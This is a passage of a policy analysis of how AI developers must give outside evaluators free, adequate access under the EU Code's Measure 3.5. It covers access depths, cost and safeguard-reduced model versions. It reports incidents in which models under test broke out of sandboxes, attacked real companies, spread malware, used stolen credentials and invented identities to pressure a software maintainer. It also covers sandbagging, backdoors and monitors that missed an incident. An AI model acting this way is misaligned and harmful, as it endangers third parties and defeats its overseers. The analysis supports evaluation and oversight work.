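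The case became more complicated on 5 November 2026, when OpenAI introduced GPT‑6 Cyber. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities within a scope that researchers set. A limited number of customers got it first, through Daybreak Red, the tier for specialised cyber models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* quotes OpenAI as saying that the model outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, even when Astra does not refuse.

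Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, calls GPT‑6 Cyber "an Astra model", and the glossary treats versions fine-tuned for different purposes as part of the same model. On that reading, GPT‑6 Cyber is the version of Astra most capable of cyberattacks. If it is instead a separate model with systemic risk, Measure 3.5 applies to it directly. Either way, OpenAI must give evaluators access to it as soon as a customer in the Union can use it, unless the exemption for similarly safe models applies.

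The opposite reading would be odd, because it would let a signatory keep its most dangerous version outside the access commitment by selling it only to selected customers. The problem goes beyond OpenAI. Dataconomy (2026) reported that Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model to around 50 organisations. Signatories can address security concerns by admitting fewer evaluators and vetting them more strictly, as Measure 3.5 allows.

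Daybreak membership is a poor substitute for evaluator access. OpenAI approves people for authorised security work and limits what they may do with the models. Testing how far a model would help an attacker is different work, and those limits may not allow it.

### What each depth of access can measure

Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator sends queries and reads the answers, sometimes with the chains of thought. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and some ability to change it. White-box access gives full access to the internals. Depth of access doesn't depend on the version of the model, so an evaluator may have black-box access to a helpful-only version or white-box access to a heavily protected one.

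Black-box access is enough to measure how often a model completes a task, how often it refuses and whether a particular trick gets past its safeguards. If the evaluator can also query a version without safeguards, comparing the two shows how much protection the safeguards add. But nobody can try every possible prompt, so a low score may mean that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluator did not find the right prompt. Charnock and colleagues also report that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular trigger sets off.

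One form of grey-box access is a view of log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each token of its answer. These help with rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it even once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can supply the answer and calculate its probability directly, because the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

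P(answer | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

The result covers only one exact wording of a dangerous answer, which can take many forms, but getting it takes far less compute than sampling. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. If a small amount of extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably had most of that skill already, and earlier tests underestimated it.

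White-box access includes the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt) and gradients (which show how a small change to an input or parameter would change the output). Evaluators can use activations to look for signs that a model is sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). Gradients let them search systematically for attacks instead of guessing at prompts. Evaluators can also alter the model's internal state to see whether hidden abilities appear.

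Deeper access makes it easier to leak or copy a company's technology, which is industry's main objection to it. Charnock and colleagues accept that log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture, but argue that companies can reduce the risk by running the analysis through an API or on site, so the parameters never leave their control.

### Measure 3.5 is less specific than Appendix 3.4

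Appendix 3.4 of the Code gives much more detail on the resources for evaluating a model. It covers the teams that test the model during a full risk assessment, and Appendix 3.5 extends those resources to the outside evaluators who take part in that assessment.

| Resource | Appendix 3.4 | Measure 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Activations, gradients and logits (raw scores for each possible next token) | As appropriate | Not mentioned |
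| Chains of thought | As appropriate | If available |
| Version with fewest safeguards | As appropriate | Required |
| Background information | System prompt, relevant training data, test sets and past results, as appropriate | Not mentioned |
| Time | At least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations | Not mentioned |
| Computing | Budget for long, parallel and repeated runs | "Adequate free access" |
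| Engineering | Budget and support, including help to find bugs | Not mentioned |

A signatory can argue from this difference that it owes researchers only black-box access. The drafters knew how to ask for activations and gradients but left them out of Measure 3.5. The omission also has a practical reason, since monitoring after release can involve many more evaluators than a release decision, and the signatory may know less about each of them.

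The argument is persuasive as a general rule, but whether access is "adequate" depends on what it is for. For example, one sign of a loss of human control would be a model that hides its abilities from testers, and it may be impossible to study that behaviour with queries alone. A researcher studying it has a reasonable case for access to log-probabilities or activations, although the wording does not guarantee either. A signatory that publishes its model's parameters avoids the dispute, because the download contains everything needed to compute log-probabilities and activations.

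Evaluators also benefit from background information, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that a provider places before every conversation). Without it, they may mistake a refusal required by those instructions for a lack of ability. Sharing the system prompt takes little effort and would often improve the results, so signatories have few good reasons to withhold it.

### The AL1 to AL3 scale

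Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level below. They designed the levels for evaluations of dangerous capabilities, mainly those done before release.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, chains of thought, helpful-only versions, checkpoints (copies saved during training), filters that can be switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days |
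| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, responses of safety filters | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines, direct access to filters | Contents of datasets, full internal test reports, filter thresholds | More than 20 business days |

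They suggest AL1 for minor updates and models with low systemic risk, AL2 for releases with significant jumps in capability, and AL3 when the decision to deploy depends on the evaluation results. They think companies can clearly provide AL2 today. AL3 is more experimental because outside evaluators had not tried white-box methods on closed models, though these methods have proved useful on open ones.

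Charnock and colleagues match each level of the scale to one part of the glossary's definition of "appropriate", which covers best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. The levels fit Measure 3.5 less well, because it calls for "adequate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues warn that they relied on public information about what companies provide, and that people can reasonably disagree about how to read the Code.

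Charnock and colleagues use Measure 3.5 to argue that AL1 should include the least protected model versions and the chains of thought. Signatories must give evaluators both after release, and Charnock and colleagues reason that the security risks and costs are similar before release. It is harder to infer from AL1 what evaluators must receive after release, because Measure 3.5 doesn't mention checkpoints, internal test results or a period of 20 business days. A researcher under the access commitment therefore gets most of AL1's access to the model but has no firm claim to the information or time that AL1 includes.

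After release, no launch date cuts the study short. But Measure 3.5 does not stop a signatory from closing an account after a week, and an evaluator who has to design new tests will need longer than that. The 20 business days in Appendix 3.4 are a sensible starting point for both kinds of work.

### The exemption for similarly safe or safer models

A signatory does not have to provide access for a given risk if it considers the model "similarly safe or safer" for that risk. Appendix 2 of the Code explains how it makes that judgment.

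The signatory first chooses a safe reference model. This can be a model that was already on the market when the Code appeared in July 2025, or one that has been through a full risk assessment with an acceptable result and whose Model Report the AI Office has received. The signatory must know enough about the reference model's architecture, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this knowledge for models the signatory developed itself. There must also be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

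The signatory then compares the new model with the reference. The new model qualifies if:

- the signatory does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the risk could arise;
- the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of ability relevant to the risk, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk;
- no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards is likely to raise the risk materially, and there are no other reasonable grounds to think it has risen.

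The signatory must allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement errors and for gaps in what it knows about the reference model.

A hypothetical company has fully assessed a large model, A, and now releases a smaller, cheaper model, B, with a new voice mode. B scores lower than A on the company's benchmarks for general ability (71 against 78), cyberattacks (40 against 52) and persuasion (33 against 35). The company finds no new way for B to assist a cyberattack and knows of no other relevant difference, so B is exempt for that risk. But B can hold spoken conversations with thousands of people at once, a scenario the company never considered for A. B is therefore not exempt for manipulation, despite its lower persuasion score, and researchers can claim access to study it.

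Suppose outsiders later show that A is much better at cyberattacks than its assessment suggested, and the company can no longer consider that risk acceptable. A then loses its status as a reference model for cyberattacks. The company has six months to find another reference model for B or apply all the measures B was exempt from, including the access commitment. Researchers who want to test B could wait six months for access, and the company may have replaced B by then.

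The glossary specifies that such comparisons concern a single version of each model, so a signatory cannot use the exemption for a cautious general version to cover a more capable specialised one. For example, GPT‑6 Cyber would be unlikely to qualify for the exemption for cyberattacks by comparison with Astra if it outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks.

Without the exemption, every minor release would require a new round of applications. Its weakness is that it relies on what the signatory already knows. Light-weight benchmarks test for expected abilities, and the last condition excludes only "known" differences, whereas outside researchers are most useful for finding unexpected ones. Allowing older models as references makes this worse, because a model released before July 2025 may never have been assessed under the Code.

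### What "free" has to cover

"Free" most plainly means that evaluators pay no fee to use the model. That rules out subscription fees and token charges, including any for hidden reasoning tokens. It should also rule out application fees and compulsory support contracts, because either would make evaluators pay for access.

An example shows how much this is worth. Suppose a group tests how well a model carries out cyberattacks in a simulated network. It has 300 tasks and runs each one five times, because the same model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Each run uses 1.5 million input tokens and 50,000 output tokens. Input dominates because the model works in many small steps and has to process the record of its earlier steps again each time. Anthropic charges $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for its Claude Opus 5.5 model. At those prices:

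| | Tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Input: 1,500 runs × 1.5 million | 2.25 billion | $9,000 |
| Output: 1,500 runs × 50,000 | 75 million | $1,500 |
| One version | | $10,500 |
| Two versions | | $21,000 |

The second version has the fewest safeguards and is assumed to cost the same to run. Caching could make the bill much lower in practice. Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for cache reads, which are input its servers have already processed and stored. If nine tenths of the input came from the cache, one version would cost about $2,800, excluding any charge for storing the text. But groups rarely get a test right the first time, and trial runs and repeats can easily double the total.

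A doctoral student could not pay $21,000, and many university groups would struggle to. For a leading AI company it is a small sum, and the true cost of providing the access is probably below the list price. OpenAI has offered far more to other users. Dataconomy reported that in April 2026 the company offered $10 million in API grants to vetted security organisations, enough for about 476 studies of this size. In September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* promised $1 billion for subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. These programmes do not count towards the access commitment, because they help defenders use the models and do not fund independent study of the models' risks, but they make it hard for a company of that size to argue that it cannot afford free research access.

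Research programmes often give each project a fixed amount of credit, which is a reasonable way to control costs if the credit is large enough for the study. One run in the example costs $7, so $1,000 would pay for 142 runs, not enough to attempt even half the tasks once. If a signatory accepts a proposal for 1,500 runs but funds only 142, the access is free but hardly adequate. It would be better to approve a budget together with the proposal and let the group ask for more if the first results show that it is needed.

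### What makes free access adequate

Rate limits, like fees, can prevent a study. Providers cap the number of tokens a customer may use each minute, mainly to share out their computing capacity. At 50,000 input tokens a minute, the 2.25 billion tokens in the example would take 31 days of continuous running for one version. Charnock and colleagues warn that such limits may prevent evaluators from getting statistically significant results. An evaluator should therefore get a limit high enough for the study, as a large business customer would.

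An evaluator who uses an API does not need hardware to run the model, because it runs on the provider's machines. If the provider instead publishes the model's parameters, the download is free, but the evaluator has to pay to run the model, and the largest models need several expensive processors at once. The Code lists publication as an acceptable route, so a signatory can argue that publishing the parameters is enough. That is probably right for a laboratory with its own servers, but a free download is of little use to a group without them. The signatory could make that group's access adequate by also offering free use of a hosted copy.

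Evaluators may need engineering help, if only to avoid wrong results. Astra has a monitor that watches for unauthorised behaviour, and OpenAI says that when it intervenes in work done through the API, the task stops. The company acknowledges that its safeguards may sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks. An evaluator who did not know this could record an interrupted run as a failure and underestimate the model's capabilities. Clear error messages and a staff member to answer questions would prevent most such mistakes. Charnock and colleagues suggest a dedicated liaison, a practice they take from outside assessments in other industries.

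The duty probably does not extend much further. Measure 3.5, unlike Appendix 3.4, does not provide for adequate staffing and engineering budgets, so signatories need not pay researchers' salaries or build their tests for them. Researchers still need funding for their work, even though access is free.

Adequate access also includes stable model versions. If a provider updates its model halfway through a study, the evaluator cannot tell whether the results changed because of the prompts or the model, and other groups cannot repeat the study. Charnock and colleagues recommend continued access to the same model even after a newer one replaces it. A provider can also change how often a model appears to refuse by changing only the filters around it. A signatory could solve most of the problem by giving each version a fixed name, recording changes to its safeguards and warning evaluators before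 it withdraws a version.

The access commitment does not clearly require a signatory to keep an old model version running after it leaves the market, because post-market monitoring ends at that point. A signatory could therefore end a study by retiring the model. The decision to retire it would usually be commercial, but the signatory could let researchers finish the runs they had planned.

### Free access and dependence on the provider

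An evaluator who receives $21,000 worth of free access from a company may hesitate to criticise it. Paying for access would not remove this risk, because the researcher would still need the provider to keep the account open, and no other company can sell access to the same closed model. The main effect of fees would be to exclude research groups without rich backers.

As with research grants, the greater danger is access that the provider can reduce or renew as it pleases. A signatory can avoid this by granting the whole allowance at the start, on published terms, and basing its size on what the study needs.

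### Help for smaller signatories

Providing free access is harder for a small company. If it admitted 20 groups with studies like the one in the example, the access would be worth $420,000 at list price, and its engineers would have to support the groups as well as run the business. Measure 3.5 therefore allows small and medium-sized signatories, and small mid-caps, to contact the AI Office, which "may provide support or resources".

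The Office has no duty to help, and the Code does not specify what form help would take. Computing time would be the most direct form. Advice on selecting evaluators, or a secure place to test the least protected version, could matter as much to a company that has never run such a programme. A request for help does not suspend the commitment, so a small signatory must still provide adequate access if the Office declines, though it can reasonably cite its size when deciding how many evaluators to admit.

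Few companies are likely to need this provision. The European Commission estimated that extending the AI Act's benefits for small firms to small mid-caps would make compliance easier for another 8,250 companies, but hardly any of them will train a model advanced enough to pose systemic risk. Those that do will already have paid for a very large training run, and giving researchers access costs little by comparison.

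## Testing models with their safeguards reduced

Under Measure 3.5, signatories must normally give outside evaluators access to both the marketed version of a model and the corresponding version "with the fewest safety mitigations implemented with regard to the systemic risk". This duty covers only safeguards against the risk under study. A group that studies cyberattacks can ask for a version without cyber safeguards, but the signatory may leave its filters against biological weapons in place.

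Most advanced models have at least two layers of protection. Refusal training changes the model itself so that it declines certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that check the model's inputs and outputs and block dangerous exchanges. A provider can switch off a classifier for a single customer, but needs a different version of the model to remove trained refusals. An evaluator given access without classifiers may therefore still be testing a heavily protected model. This was the case with GPT‑5.6 Sol when its classifiers were removed.

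### Must a signatory build a helpful-only version?

The Code gives the helpful-only version, "if it exists", as an example of the least protected model version. A signatory without one does not have to train one for researchers, but it must still give them access to the least protected version it has, which means at least switching off the classifiers.

The version with the fewest mitigations does not have to be on the market. Measure 3.5 sets that requirement only for the first kind of access, so an internal test version counts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that the company sometimes uses helpful-only versions in testing. If it has made one for a model on the market, it could hardly tell an applicant that no such version exists.

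Under this reading, a company seems to benefit from never making a helpful-only version, or from deleting it after launch. The rules for full risk assessments reduce that incentive. Appendix 3.2 requires signatories to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant attackers could, and the methods it lists include fine-tuning. A company that tested only a version that refuses harmful requests would struggle to show that it had met this requirement. Most signatories with a dangerous model should therefore have something close to a helpful-only version by the time they release the model.

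Some safeguards cannot be switched off. The Code's examples of mitigations include filtering the training data, and a company that removed hazardous biology texts before training has no unfiltered copy of the model. To make one, it would have to train a second model from the start, at enormous expense. The Code sensibly does not require this, because it includes the qualifier "if it exists".

### How far a signatory can narrow access

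Signatories may give fewer evaluators access to the least protected version, under stricter criteria and tighter security, but access must still be free and adequate, and evaluators must still get the version that Measure 3.5 describes. For example, a signatory that gives twenty groups access to the marketed version could give only two groups access to the least protected one, but it could not refuse everyone.

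Security measures are harder to judge, because a signatory could use them to bring the safeguards back. Keeping the model in a locked room is a security measure, but a filter that blocks questions on the subject of the study is a safety mitigation, whatever the signatory calls it. An evaluator working behind that filter no longer has the promised version. A monitor that ends a run when the model tries to leave its test environment falls in between. It does not affect the results as long as the model stays inside, so a signatory can reasonably require it.

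Anthropic already manually vets users who get models without certain classifier restrictions. It checks whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with Anthropic's policies and how it protects information. These criteria are also reasonable for the least protected version. But if a usage policy forbids requests that testers have to make, the signatory must exempt testing, because otherwise no honest applicant could meet the criteria.

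### What a version without refusals reveals

Suppose a test consists of 100 proxy tasks, which are harmless but require the same skills as dangerous ones. The model is able to solve 60 of them, but it refuses 90% of requests at random. It will attempt about 10 tasks and solve about 6:

100 × (1 − 0.9) × 0.6 = 6

Without refusals, it scores 60. Both scores are correct, but they answer different questions.

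| Question | What to measure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| What is the model capable of? | The version without refusals | 60 |
| What does a user get who asks once and gives up? | The marketed version | About 6 |
| How much do the safeguards prevent for that user? | The difference | About 54 |

Residual risk is the risk that remains with the safeguards in place. The score of 6 is a poor estimate of it because attackers try again after a refusal. If each request has an independent 90% chance of being refused, a user who asks up to ten times per task gets the model to attempt 1 − 0.9^10, or 65%, of the tasks and obtains about 39 solutions. With up to 22 tries per task, the user obtains about 54, close to the model's full ability. To measure residual risk, an evaluator has to attack the marketed version with the persistence and skill of a real adversary.

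Real refusals are not random, which makes the marketed model's score even harder to interpret. The model scores 0 if the ten tasks it attempts are all beyond its ability, and 10 if it can solve them all. With only ten attempts, an estimate of its ability from the attempted tasks alone (6 out of 10 in the example) has a 95% confidence interval of about 26% to 88%, and even that assumes random refusals. Access to the helpful-only version removes most of this guesswork, though that version is an imperfect guide to the marketed model because the two were trained differently and may differ slightly in ability.

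The higher the model's capability score, the more its safety depends on the safeguards. If the model could solve only 3 of the 100 tasks, weak safeguards would matter little. With a score of 60, the argument that the model is safe rests almost entirely on the safeguards, so outsiders need to test whether they hold. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on its work with two government testing bodies, similarly says that independent evaluation of mitigations becomes more important as capabilities advance.

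### Models that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's parameters, users can run the model on their own machines without the company's classifiers and monitoring, and can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. In the example, the capability score of 60 is then the better estimate of residual risk, and it may be too low if users improve the model further. Filtering the training data offers more lasting protection, because users have to train the model on the missing material instead of just removing a refusal.

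Researchers can download the model, remove its refusals and test the result without permission, although they may damage the model's abilities in the process. A signatory that has its own helpful-only version would save them this work by sharing it. Publishing that version for everyone would also satisfy the access commitment, but it would be reckless if the model has dangerous skills.

The findings may also come too late. A company can add a filter to a hosted model within days of a warning, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. For downloadable models, testing without safeguards is most valuable before release, when the access commitment does not apply.

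Publicly downloadable models also affect how strictly a signatory can justify guarding a closed one. Commitment 6 of the Code exempts a model from its security duties if a more capable model is already free to download. By the same logic, a signatory would struggle to justify strict access controls on a version with reduced safeguards if that version could do no more harm than a downloadable model with its refusals removed.

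### The risks of giving outsiders such a version

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to help carry out a cyberattack. They also warn that evaluators who can fine-tune a model or query its classifiers learn which attacks get through, and that this knowledge would help adversaries if it leaked. A firm that tests for several companies might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues consider leaks unlikely and think companies can probably manage the risks. The Code withdraws its protection from evaluators who intentionally endanger public safety, but this deters only people who expect to be caught.

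Attackers can steal model access from honest evaluators. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its API keys in March 2026 and used a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, and it treated both incidents as near misses. The stolen key gave access only to public models. If it had given access to a helpful-only version, the thieves would have been able to use a model that the provider had judged too dangerous to sell.

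These two risks come from people. In summer 2026, several developers and testers disclosed that the models under test had themselves attacked outside systems.

### Models under test that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The models then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and on 30 July it reported three more incidents, all in environments belonging to Irregular, an outside evaluation partner.

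Each of Anthropic's tests was a capture-the-flag exercise in which the model had to break into a fictional network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It did so in four separate runs, and obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of data.
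- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, where 15 outside systems ran it within about an hour. It then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's systems.
- An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's public products, but they were not helpful-only versions and still had their safety training. Trained refusals did not prevent the attacks, because a model is unlikely to refuse instructions to attack a fictional network. The danger came from where the model looked for the target.

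The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different kind of incident in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models, in which the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five, and GPT‑5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

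The worst of these actions were part of an attempt to slip harmful code into publicly used open-source software. The agent invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve the change, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but admitted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. The rate of one in five is a poor guide to ordinary use, since some of the task instructions were faulty and led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. In other runs, though, agents broke the rules even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

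Dey, in *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks*, reported that Meta had also had a similar incident.

None of these tests is known to have run under Measure 3.5. Anthropic and AISI do not mention the Code in their accounts. Anthropic's incidents happened during regular pre-release evaluations with a partner it had chosen, while AISI had access as a "trusted testing partner" of the developers. The incidents are still relevant to the access commitment because a researcher testing cyber capabilities under Measure 3.5 would be running similar models with similar safeguards missing.

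### Was the test environment or the model at fault?

In its first account, Anthropic mostly blamed the test environment. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had been given false information about the internet. It also found some encouragement in the newest model being the only one to stop.

In September, Anthropic revised that view. By then it had found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic's first search had missed the relevant runs. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no further incidents as serious as the four.

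The company also reran parts of the first three incidents with altered evidence. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model had apparently stopped by luck, because it carried on in most reruns. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to reasoning biased towards whatever allowed the model to continue, and to recklessness in pursuing the task. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time, although Anthropic is unsure how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour.

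Both explanations are partly right, and they lead to different precautions. Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, so the first precaution is a secure test environment. But if better-behaved models still take harmful actions in almost a third of simulated runs, evaluators cannot rely on the model to detect that something has gone wrong.

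### The halt in testing and the new conditions

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. Internal tests resumed after a brief pause, but external tests of unreleased models took longer to resume. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced on 31 August that they were running again. For part of that time, Anthropic could test its models' cyber capabilities but its outside evaluators could not.

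Measure 3.5 has no provision for suspending access. A signatory could defend a short suspension as a security measure, especially if evaluators can still use the marketed version. That defence would weaken the longer the signatory itself kept testing the least protected version.

The restart came with conditions for every organisation that tests Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards:

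- By default, the test environment has no internet access and can connect only to the model's API. Evaluators verify this before each evaluation.
- Before starting, they have the model look for ways out of the environment, under close supervision, and check that the task has a solution.
- The instructions define what the model may and may not touch. They should read "do not access the internet" rather than "you have no internet access", which may turn out to be false.
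- A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic throughout, and ends the run if the model goes beyond its limits.

Anthropic follows the same rules internally and has added a classifier that blocks attempts to escape before they take effect. AISI now requires its testers to justify internet access each time, and it is introducing live monitoring and extra checks that tasks are solvable. According to Dey, OpenAI went further and slowed much of its model development while it secured its training and test environments.

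Anthropic's conditions do not formally cover research on released models, but the company is preparing similar ones for partners who use Mythos 5, and signatories will very likely apply them to evaluators under Measure 3.5. The conditions suit tests in which a model acts on its own with software tools. A biologist who sends written questions to a helpful-only model needs to protect the password and the answers, but does not need most of the other precautions.

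Two of the conditions can hinder good research. Real attackers have the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. Anthropic will consider exceptions, but it then helps decide how the outside test works. Requiring every task to have a solution makes sense for measuring skill, but a researcher who studies loss of control may want to see what a model does when no permitted solution exists. Anthropic has since added such a test to its own checks before release. Outside evaluators should be able to run one too, in an environment where every outside system the model appears to reach is simulated.

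### What security costs in independence

Staged access is the mildest restriction. An evaluator starts with the marketed version, moves on to one without classifiers and gets the helpful-only version only if the study needs it. The provider can judge whether to trust the evaluator before handing over anything dangerous. But it also learns the evaluator's findings at each stage, and could deny the next stage to a group with embarrassing results. Published conditions for each stage, with a deadline for the decision, would make it harder to deny access for that reason.

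Secure facilities protect the model much better but restrict the evaluator more. In *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, Soni and Mehraj describe a review of OpenAI's internal monitoring in July and August 2026 by METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit. Each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on OpenAI's devices. They found several serious flaws despite the close supervision. But they had agreed to publish only a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact, and they could not disclose the redactions independently.

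Working on site did not require that last restriction. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, METR may publish its assessments without prior approval, subject only to limited redactions on matters such as customer data. Both arrangements concern a company's internal systems and go well beyond Measure 3.5, but a signatory that offers evaluators a secure room can adopt METR's publication terms as easily as those of the earlier arrangement. Even under those terms, the provider owns the computers and may be able to see the tests as the evaluator writes them.

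Evaluators lose little independence by working in an isolated test environment if they build and check it themselves. They can prove to the provider that it is sealed without revealing what they test in it.

A provider that logs and reads every prompt can detect misuse quickly, but it also sees the evaluator's unpublished methods and early results, and could adjust the model before the evaluator reports. The provider does not need all of this information. Charnock and colleagues suggest audit trails of who connected and what they did, temporary accounts that expire automatically, and separation of duties. With duties separated, a small security team could hold the logs and open their content only after an alert, while the staff who develop the model never see it.

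Anthropic's September analysis gives another reason not to rely on reading every transcript. Anthropic's new monitors, which review transcripts afterwards using the model's chain of thought, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. AISI discovered its own incident through unusual network traffic. A signatory should therefore first ask for records of outside connections, which give it a useful warning while revealing little about the evaluator's questions.

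All these precautions take money and skilled staff. A large testing organisation can build a hardened environment and run a live monitor, but a university group with two doctoral students probably cannot. If the signatory makes both a condition of access without helping to provide them, it will exclude such groups as effectively as a fee would. The signatory could offer a ready-made environment, as long as evaluators may inspect it and bring their own tests. They would have good reason to inspect it, since neither Anthropic nor its partner had noticed the open internet connection in Anthropic's incidents.

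## Protection from retaliation, use of test data and the right to publish

Testing a model for dangerous behaviour usually breaks its provider's terms of service, for example by asking for malware or looking for a way round a filter. The terms exist to deter misuse, but they also let the provider ban or even sue a researcher who was only checking the safeguards. Under Measure 3.5, signatories promise not to retaliate against evaluators in these ways, delay publication for long or use test data for other purposes.

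### Account bans and the fear of lawsuits

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor et al., 2024) draws on a review of seven AI companies' policies and the writers' own experience of testing models. It reports that researchers had lost accounts at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was showing that its image generator reproduced copyrighted work. The company gave no warning or refund, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses to prevent new accounts.

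Researchers feared lawsuits more often than they faced them. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue over unauthorised access to its computers, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue people who bypass technical protections. Companies had used such laws against security researchers. OpenAI had also asked a court to dismiss a copyright case by the *New York Times*, alleging that the newspaper's research into OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

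Longpre and colleagues report that researchers responded by studying milder attacks and sharing sensitive findings only with close contacts. They acknowledge that this evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway. It shows that companies closed accounts but cannot show how much research was never done.

### The safe harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow certain rules. Longpre and colleagues proposed two, one legal and one technical. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue over good-faith research, would treat it as authorised and would waive any terms of service that prohibit it. Under the technical one, the company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer appeals and restore accounts it had closed wrongly. In return, researchers would respect privacy, avoid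 disruption, report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The main dispute is over who decides whether research is in good faith. Anthropic and Meta reserved that decision for themselves, which Longpre and colleagues considered essential to change. To the worry that attackers would claim to be researchers, Longpre and colleagues reply that protection would depend on what people did, which they would have to justify afterwards, so misuse would remain as punishable as before.

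That works for lawsuits, but a company has to decide within minutes whether to block a suspicious account. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for misuse of their API keys. Companies could still choose only a few friendly partners, so an independent appeal after a suspension is the simpler remedy.

### What companies have changed since

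More than 350 researchers and advocates supported the proposal in an open letter. A year later, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) recorded some progress. OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "model issues research" and some academic safety research, Cohere allowed stress testing of its API, and Anthropic had started paying for certain jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards). But no major developer offered comprehensive protection, and Klyman and colleagues urged lawmakers to require it if companies did not act.

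In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research (HackerOne, 2026). A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action against researchers, grants them limited exemptions from its terms of service and supports them if third parties bring claims over authorised research. The safe harbour covers only systems the company owns or controls.

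Under HackerOne's guidance, a company that adopts the standard may not decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and it cannot withdraw protection retroactively. HackerOne describes the standard as aligned with several published recommendations, including *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper on how outsiders should disclose flaws in general-purpose AI. HackerOne applies its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default, but companies must opt in to the one for AI.

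Many company policies still focus on conventional security. IBM (2025) limits its safe harbour to research on security flaws. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, excludes adversarial testing of its models, and its safe harbour applies to people who, in Anthropic's "sole determination", act in good faith. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 uses the same phrase and puts jailbreaks out of scope, although Anthropic invites people to report them by email. The company runs a separate bounty for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards whatever the request.

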